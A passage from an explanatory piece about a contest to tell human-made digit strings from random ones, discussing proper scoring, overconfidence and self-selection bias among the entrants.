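points, where the error is the distance between the stated probability and the truth, with 1 for a computer's string and 0 for a person's. An entrant who said 50% got no points, one who was certain and right got 1 point, and one who was certain and wrong lost 3.

The winning entry scored 28.5 points, and four others scored above 15. If only those five entrants had posted their results, telling human strings from random ones would have seemed like a fairly common skill. But the average score was −5.5, and 14 of the 27 entries scored below zero, so most entrants would have done better by answering 50% every time.

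The entrants may still have been able to tell the strings apart to some extent. The most useful clue was the length of the runs. Ten of the 62 human strings had no run of five identical digits, compared with only about 0.5% of random strings of that length. The entrants scored badly because they were all overconfident, which a contest that counted only correct answers would not have shown. Someone who judges 70% of the strings correctly but is always 90% sure gets an expected score of exactly zero, because the points lost on the wrong answers cancel out the points gained on the right ones.

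Some distortions remained even though every entry was scored. Recognition went to the top entries, and at least two entrants said they had made their probabilities more extreme to improve their chance of winning. This can be sensible for someone who cares only about coming near the top, but it lowers the expected score. Two of the computer's strings also had, by chance, so few zeros that they looked fake, and most entrants lost a few points as a result. Some people had made their strings from birthdays, song lyrics or the digits of pi, so the first round measured their ingenuity as well as their intuition about chance.

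The contest and the Fourmilab experiment also drew only people who wanted to take part, and even a complete log can't correct for that. Suppose a key-press program predicts careful players 55% of the time and careless ones 70% of the time. Its average score would be 58% on a puzzle forum where 80% of players are careful, and 67% on a site where 80% are careless. Both figures would be accurate for the people who played, but neither would measure how well the program predicts people in general. To measure that, a researcher would have to choose the participants first, ask them all to make the same number of presses, and include the results of those who gave up.
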